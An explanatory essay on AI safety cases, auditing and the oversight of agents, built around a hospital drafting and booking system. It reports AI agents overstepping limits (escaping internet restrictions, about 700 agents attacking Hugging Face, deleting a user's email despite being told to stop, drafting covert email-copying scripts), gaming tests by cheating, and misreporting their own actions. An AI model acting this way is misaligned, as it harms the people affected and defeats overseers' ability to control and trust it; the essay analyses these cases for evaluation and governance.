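Standards set out what a supplier should do, while a safety case requires the supplier to argue that the result is safe. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The burden of proof is on whoever wants to use the system. A safety case has a main claim, evidence, an argument that connects the two, and rebuttals, which are possible reasons to doubt the claim and the answers to them.

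*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system, usually enclosing the parts they control. If the boundary is too narrow, it leaves out risks they are responsible for, and if it is too wide, they have to answer for things they can't change. They then state the conditions in which the system has to be safe (the operational design domain), because no system is safe everywhere. They usually assume that people will use it as intended. Safety work starts with development and continues until the system is retired.

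The hospital would include the model, the search step, the standing instructions and the signing doctor in the boundary, but not the next doctor, who reads the summary. The conditions might be general medical wards and stays of up to a week. The main claim could be that having the system draft summaries for doctors to check adds no more than three percentage points to the share of signed summaries that could harm a patient. This is the margin in the trial described earlier.

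The argument is that this was true during the trial and that nothing important has changed since. It depends on four smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Rebuttal | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The margin held in the trial | Reviewers compared signed summaries with full records | Doctors checked more carefully because they knew they were in a trial | Review 100 signed summaries every month |
| The system is the one the hospital tested | The supplier's written promise to announce changes | The supplier may change a filter and think it too minor to mention | Run 300 stored records through the whole system each month and compare error rates |
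| The patients are like those in the trial | The software won't draft for stays of more than a week | A patient who returns after three days has a short stay but a long history | Exclude readmitted patients until the hospital has tested such cases |
| Staff would notice a serious fault and stop the system | In a drill, staff reported a planted fault and switched the system off within an hour | Nobody reports an omission that nobody has seen | Have a pharmacist phone a sample of patients |

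The rebuttals are useful even if the hospital can answer them all. The one about readmitted patients changes how the hospital would use the system, and a team that collected only favourable evidence might never have thought of it.

All four claims have to be true. If the hospital is 95% sure of each, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as

4 × 5% = 20%

so the hospital can be sure of only 80% for the whole argument, although each part looks solid. With twenty such claims, it could not be sure of anything by this reasoning, and even if the doubts were independent, the chance that all twenty were true would be just 36%. A longer safety case can therefore be a weaker one.

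It is not obvious who should write the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, but it leaves out companies that build products on those models, which probably include the hospital's supplier. The supplier knows how it makes updates and the hospital knows its wards, so they would have to write the case together. Neither could say much about how the underlying model was trained.

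### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions. Days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Models sometimes learn to earn rewards by cheating in these runs. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

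According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's training guidelines call for penalising models that exploit their tests, attacking the company's own containment to find gaps, and storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. The guidelines do not cover deployment. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report, adds that a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any one of them could stop the run.

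thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the full list would be a great improvement but not enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about its reliance on enumerating risks, since nobody can list a danger they haven't thought of. He would also record an incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. This seems right, because otherwise a company with good containment could collect years of clean records from a model that keeps trying to escape.

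Long doubts that the method carries over to advanced AI, because applying it raises unsolved scientific problems about how such systems work. Even the first step, drawing the system's boundary, looks difficult. Before an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, hardly anyone would have considered a government website when drawing the boundary of a training run. The hospital's drafting system can't search for websites, so engineers' methods suit it much better.

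OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company has introduced safety cases, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. An internal advisory group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. None of these reviewers is an outsider, so customers still have to rely on OpenAI's own account of the result.

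### A shared measure that outsiders can't check

On 30 November OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before building models beyond a given level of capability. One argument for common limits is that a cautious company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes another argument, that standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence".

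OpenAI wants to set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives a passage of *n* tokens the probability *P*, its perplexity on that passage is

P^(−1/n)

and lower is better. The figure depends on how the developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models both give a passage a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰⁰. If one divides it into 100 tokens, its perplexity is 2⁴, or 16. If the other divides it into 200, its perplexity is 2², or 4, although it predicted the passage no better. Counting characters instead of tokens would solve this problem, but the laboratories would also need a test passage that none of them had used in training.

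OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A shared measure helps outsiders only if someone outside the company can apply it, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because the company calculated them with internal code. OpenAI's proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

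### Who does the checking

Cen and Alur distinguish auditors by who employs them. Internal auditors belong to the organisation they check. It hires external auditors from elsewhere, usually under an agreement that sets the scope of their work. Third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, have no such tie. What each can achieve also depends on what they may see and what happens if they find something wrong:

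| Who checks | Access | Independence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's managers, reviewing a safety case | Almost everything | Little, since the company employs them | Each can stop a run |
| An auditor whom the company hires | Whatever the agreement allows | Partial, since the company pays | A report, which may have legal consequences |
| The European AI Office | It can inspect companies and demand information | High | Fines |
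| Journalists and non-profits | What they can test or sources tell them | High | Publicity |

The people with the best access are generally the least independent. Regulators can have both access and independence because a law can require a company to give them access. Under the July 2026 changes, the AI Office can fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day that an infringement continues. For a company that takes in 36.5 billion euros a year, that is up to 5 million euros a day. However, the Office supervises only certain systems, including some that companies build on general-purpose models. A national authority may be responsible for the hospital's supplier.

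An audit by a hired auditor can also have force if a law requires it. Cen and Alur compare two such laws. New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and a public summary of the results, with fines of up to $1,500 per instance. The EU requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their annual worldwide turnover. A large employer might accept the New York fine as a business expense, but the European fine is too large for any platform to do so.

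California's 2025 law on frontier AI relies mainly on companies' own promises. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A developer can revise the plan but has to publish the change and the reasons for it, so a company that dropped a pledge to pause would at least have to explain why. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in implementing the law to matter elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The law may already have some influence abroad, since OpenAI uses a single framework for both it and the European law.

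### Paperwork, fees and certifiers

An old complaint about safety rules is that people fill in the forms and change nothing. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared it had treated it as paperwork because they assumed an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. They missed the danger that probably caused the fire. A hospital could easily make the same assumption about an AI drafting system after a year without incidents.

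David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in autumn 2026 and made a similar complaint about AI companies. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he thinks rules and new laws are not enough unless the culture changes, and that labs should have redundant protections like those at nuclear plants and busy airports. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi agrees with Robinson about culture and argues that people determined to get around a rule will always find a way.

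But Robinson's own examples have plenty of rules. Nuclear plants and airports combine a careful culture with licences, inspections and investigations, and it is hard to see how an outsider could check the culture without them. A written safety case also helps conscientious employees, because they can point to a particular claim that is false. And some requirements are harder to satisfy on paper. A hospital can file a form stating that its doctors check every draft even if they don't, but the form can't make 100 signed summaries agree with the patients' records.

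Paying for one's own audit creates a more obvious problem. An auditor who fails a client may lose its fees, and other clients may choose somebody more lenient. Financial auditors have the same conflict, which countries have tried to control by auditing the auditors, through the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States and the Financial Reporting Council in Britain. Limits on how long an auditor can keep a client, such as the ten consecutive years that Cen and Alur report for Europe's platform audits, also help a little, since an auditor in its last year has no future fees from that client to protect. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and bill the company, so that the company could no longer reward leniency.

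The final objection is that a hospital that can't judge a supplier may be no better at judging the supplier's certifier. Several of Vereschak and colleagues' interviewees thought that a certificate's value depends on its issuer, and a simple calculation supports their view. Suppose 70% of suppliers meet a standard, and a certifier passes 95% of those and 40% of the others. A certified supplier then has an 85% chance of meeting the standard. If the certifier passed only 10% of the others, the chance would be 96%. If it passed everyone, the chance would be 70%, the same as without a certificate.

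The certifier may still be easier to judge than the supplier, because certifiers have a record with many companies. The hospital could ask how many applicants the certifier has refused and whether it has ever withdrawn a certificate. The hospital could also pick one finding, such as that the supplier tests every update before release, and ask for the latest update's test results.

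## What must change when the system acts on a user's behalf?

So far the hospital's system has only produced drafts, and a doctor has read each one before it could affect a patient. Suppose the supplier now offers a version that also books the follow-up appointments listed in the signed summary and sends the prescriptions to a pharmacy. The system is then an agent, and nobody specifies each of its actions in advance. This saves the staff work, but they no longer see most of the steps.

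### What the contract has to add

A contract for drafts only has to describe acceptable output. An agent can produce exactly the right result in an unacceptable way. A scan booked for the right week looks the same in the diary whether the agent found a free slot or cancelled another patient's scan to make one. The contract therefore has to state the goal, the means the agent may use, the limits of its authority, when it must ask, and which of its actions people can undo. The hospital's might look like this:

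| Clause | Follow-up appointments | Prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Book every follow-up in the signed summary by its due date | Send every prescription the doctor has signed to the patient's pharmacy before she goes home |
| Permitted means | The booking system, through the agent's own account | The prescribing software, through the agent's own account |
| Limits of authority | Free slots only, with no change to any other patient's booking | No change to a drug, dose or quantity |
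| When to ask | No slot is free in time, or the summary gives no date | The summary and the drug chart disagree, or the software raises an allergy warning |
| What people can undo | A booking, if somebody notices the mistake before the due date | A prescription, until the pharmacy hands over the drug |

The hospital also has to say who can give permission when the agent asks for it. Here only the signing doctor can, so a sentence in a patient's notes or a message from another agent doesn't count. Manzini and colleagues warn that assistants acting for different people may compete for the same service. If two patients need the last available scan, a rule written by the hospital should decide who gets it.

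The last row affects how much checking each action needs. Under the earlier rule, a check is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents outweighs the effort of checking. When a clerk can find and cancel a wrong booking the same afternoon, the harm is small, so the agent can book first and the clerk can review the bookings later. A patient may swallow the wrong drug within an hour of collecting it, so a doctor should approve each prescription before the agent sends it.

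Finally, the contract needs a way for the agent to fail. If it can't reach the goal within its limits, it must stop and report what it did and what it left undone. For a single discharge, the success function S returns 1 if

(the agent reached the goal, or stopped and reported) and every action was within its authority

An agent that always stopped would satisfy the first contract perfectly, so the hospital needs a second one on how often the agent finishes the job when it could. The two contracts are in tension, because training an agent to persist can also make it more likely to bypass obstacles it should respect.

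Small risks add up over many actions. If an agent exceeds its authority in one action out of 1,000 and each discharge takes 20 actions, the chance of at least one breach per discharge is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

assuming that the actions are independent. With 20,000 discharges a year, that is about 400 patients.

### Permission that people give too easily

The hospital could write these limits into the agent's instructions, or it could build software that blocks forbidden actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. If her email software had required her approval for each deletion, protecting her messages would have depended less on the agent following her instruction.

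Approval also has a weakness, which Yan tested on 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused every action. A model reviewed the actions for a second group. A third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

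Standing rules stopped the smallest share of unwanted actions, 20 percentage points less than case-by-case approval and 14.5 points less than the model. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Users had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group. The three arrangements differed in several ways at once, so the study can't show exactly why the rules did worse, and doctors might be more careful with real prescriptions than volunteers were with imaginary emails. Still, the hospital should use "never" for anything it can rule out in advance, such as changing a dose, and save "ask" for cases that need a doctor's judgement.

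### Success by forbidden means

A developer could report that its agent completes 95% of tasks but not how often the agent broke the rules to complete them. Suppose the hospital tests the agent on 200 old discharges in a copy of its booking system. The agent makes every booking on time in 190 of them, but in 12 of those 190 it also moves another patient's appointment. If the hospital counts the 12 as successes, the agent scores 95%. If it counts them as failures, the score is 89%. If it excludes them, the score is 178 out of 188, or about 95%.

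METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, faced the same choice in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the choice greatly changed the result. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of software task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same setup. By METR's definition, a model cheats when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows, such as extracting hidden code that contains the expected answer.

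| If cheating counts as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (those attempts are discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The middle interval is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the informative long tasks. The rate of cheating can also depend on how a task is worded, not only on the model.

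Even METR's usual method doesn't measure respect for limits, because a low score could come from a model that tried honestly and failed or from one that could have solved the task but cheated. A hospital would want to know which, because it could safely give the honest model more help but would need to restrict the other more tightly. It therefore needs to know both how often each agent reaches the goal by permitted means and how often the agent does anything forbidden, whether or not it reaches the goal.

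### Measuring whether agents keep to their scope

Researchers began building tests for the second figure in 2026. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) gives agents 30 security tasks in which the only way to reach the goal is to break the stated scope, so a trustworthy agent has to fail the tasks. Each task also has a version with no scope, which shows whether the agent can take the forbidden route. If it can, but doesn't when the scope forbids it, inability doesn't explain its restraint. But with only 30 tasks, an agent that never broke scope could still do so in about 10% of similar cases, by the rule of three.

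Most agents will seldom face a task they cannot complete within the rules. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, studied harmless requests that an agent can complete without overstepping. In one, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files and an old file with the only copy of some passwords. Three of the four products tested also deleted the password file. The researchers call an action "overeager" if the request did not explicitly or implicitly authorise it and it either changes something or reads something sensitive. By this definition, an agent that opened the records of patients on another ward would be overeager even if it changed nothing.

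The researchers ran about 7,500 trials over 500 such scenarios and found that stating the scope in the request can hide an agent's tendency to overstep. In one set of scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated explicitly what the user had agreed to, but it overstepped in 17.1% of them when the researchers removed only that statement. A test that always states the limits is therefore weak evidence of how an agent behaves when users forget to state them, as they usually do. The finding is partly good news for the hospital, which writes its instructions once and can include the limits.

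The software around the model mattered even more. OpenHands, a product designed to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model inside it. The rates for the other three products ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. Changing the model within a single product also changed the rate by up to 15.9 percentage points, so neither a good model nor a product designed to ask first is enough by itself.

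### Agents beyond their authority in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were communicating, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many of their tasks were impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Agents joined in although they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading, so the details are less certain than the main findings.

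OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that hesitated because it had no permission to touch an outside company's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. Other agents refused to take part. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, to keep to their original task and permissions, and to ask or stop safely when a task is broken.

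METR also found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications of what the agent had done. An agent's record of its own actions is therefore weak evidence that it kept to its contract. The hospital could copy all the controls that Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) describes at some American banks. These banks now prevent their agents from accessing activity records and passwords, and limit how long an agent can keep working. One source said that banks treat agents more like employees, with defined permissions and a record of whether a person approved each action.

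In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission and was less reliable in explaining what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The model had improved on "laziness", the habit of giving up when a task gets hard. The hospital's two contracts conflict in the same way, and OpenAI had evidently not yet found a satisfactory balance.

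OpenAI's later models have had mixed results. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model released in October, is more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope and to admit what it couldn't do. In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. By then it had resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. An agent with this fault might book four of a patient's five follow-ups and not mention that the fifth clinic was full.

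Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes another case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. An agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects but is not sure that this was an unintended effect of training models to resist malicious instructions.

### Is an agent still a tool?

Shen, who treats a model as a tool, discards integrity as a basis for trusting it and keeps only ability and predictability. These incidents make that position harder to defend. An agent that borrows a nurse's login whenever the booking system refuses its own is able, and it becomes predictable once the hospital has seen it do this a few times. But it doesn't adhere to principles that the hospital accepts, which is how Mayer and colleagues define integrity. Judging by GPT-6.1 Astra, integrity can get worse while ability improves.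 Manzini and colleagues likewise say that AI systems are "not mere tools", because they can depart from the goals of their users and even of their developers. They still don't think an assistant can truly betray anyone.

The opposing view is that people caused these failures. OpenAI gave its agents many tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and had rewarded similar cheating during training. It ran the tests without the safeguards and monitoring it uses elsewhere. An internal team had seen early signs of trouble in late May, but the right people did not act on them. OpenAI later repeated the tests and found that using its public product's software and instructions could reduce the tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. Qu and colleagues similarly found that the same model behaved very differently in different products. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises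 need to gain control of their own AI*, the security executive Evgeny Zaretskov says that an organisation stays accountable for its agent because it chose the system and decided its authority.

This second view seems right about responsibility. If the hospital's agent cancels a stranger's scan, the stranger's complaint is against the hospital and perhaps the supplier. Copies of one model can act differently because of random choices or because they have read different messages, so the refusals in July are compatible with the agents being tools and don't prove that some had a conscience.

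Evaluators still have reason to assess integrity. Shen could reply that staying within authority is a behaviour like any other and belongs in the contract, which works for limits that somebody has thought of. But an agent chooses its own means, and the hospital can't list every bad one. It also has to know how the agent tends to behave in situations the contract doesn't cover, which is much of what people want to know about a new employee's integrity. Evaluators can measure this tendency, at least roughly, without assuming that anything matters to the agent.

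Part of the hundredfold fall may come from software that blocks bad actions and part from instructions that the model follows. OpenAI doesn't separate the two in its account, but the difference matters if a safeguard fails. Like the staff of Ryan's sexist employer, the hospital has good reason to worry about what its agent would do without the restraints.

Training aimed at known incidents may not resolve concerns about misbehaviour. Riley reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI trained a model for security research to stay within authorised targets and tested it partly on a scenario drawn from the July attack. Even if the model does well on that test, the next breach may look different. METR says it might become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

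Before connecting its agent to real patients, the hospital could test it in a sealed copy of the booking and prescribing software, with the blocks on forbidden actions switched off. The test should include cases where no slot is free in time. If the agent moves other patients' appointments in the test, only the blocks would prevent it from doing so in real use, and the hospital would have to decide whether to rely on them alone.
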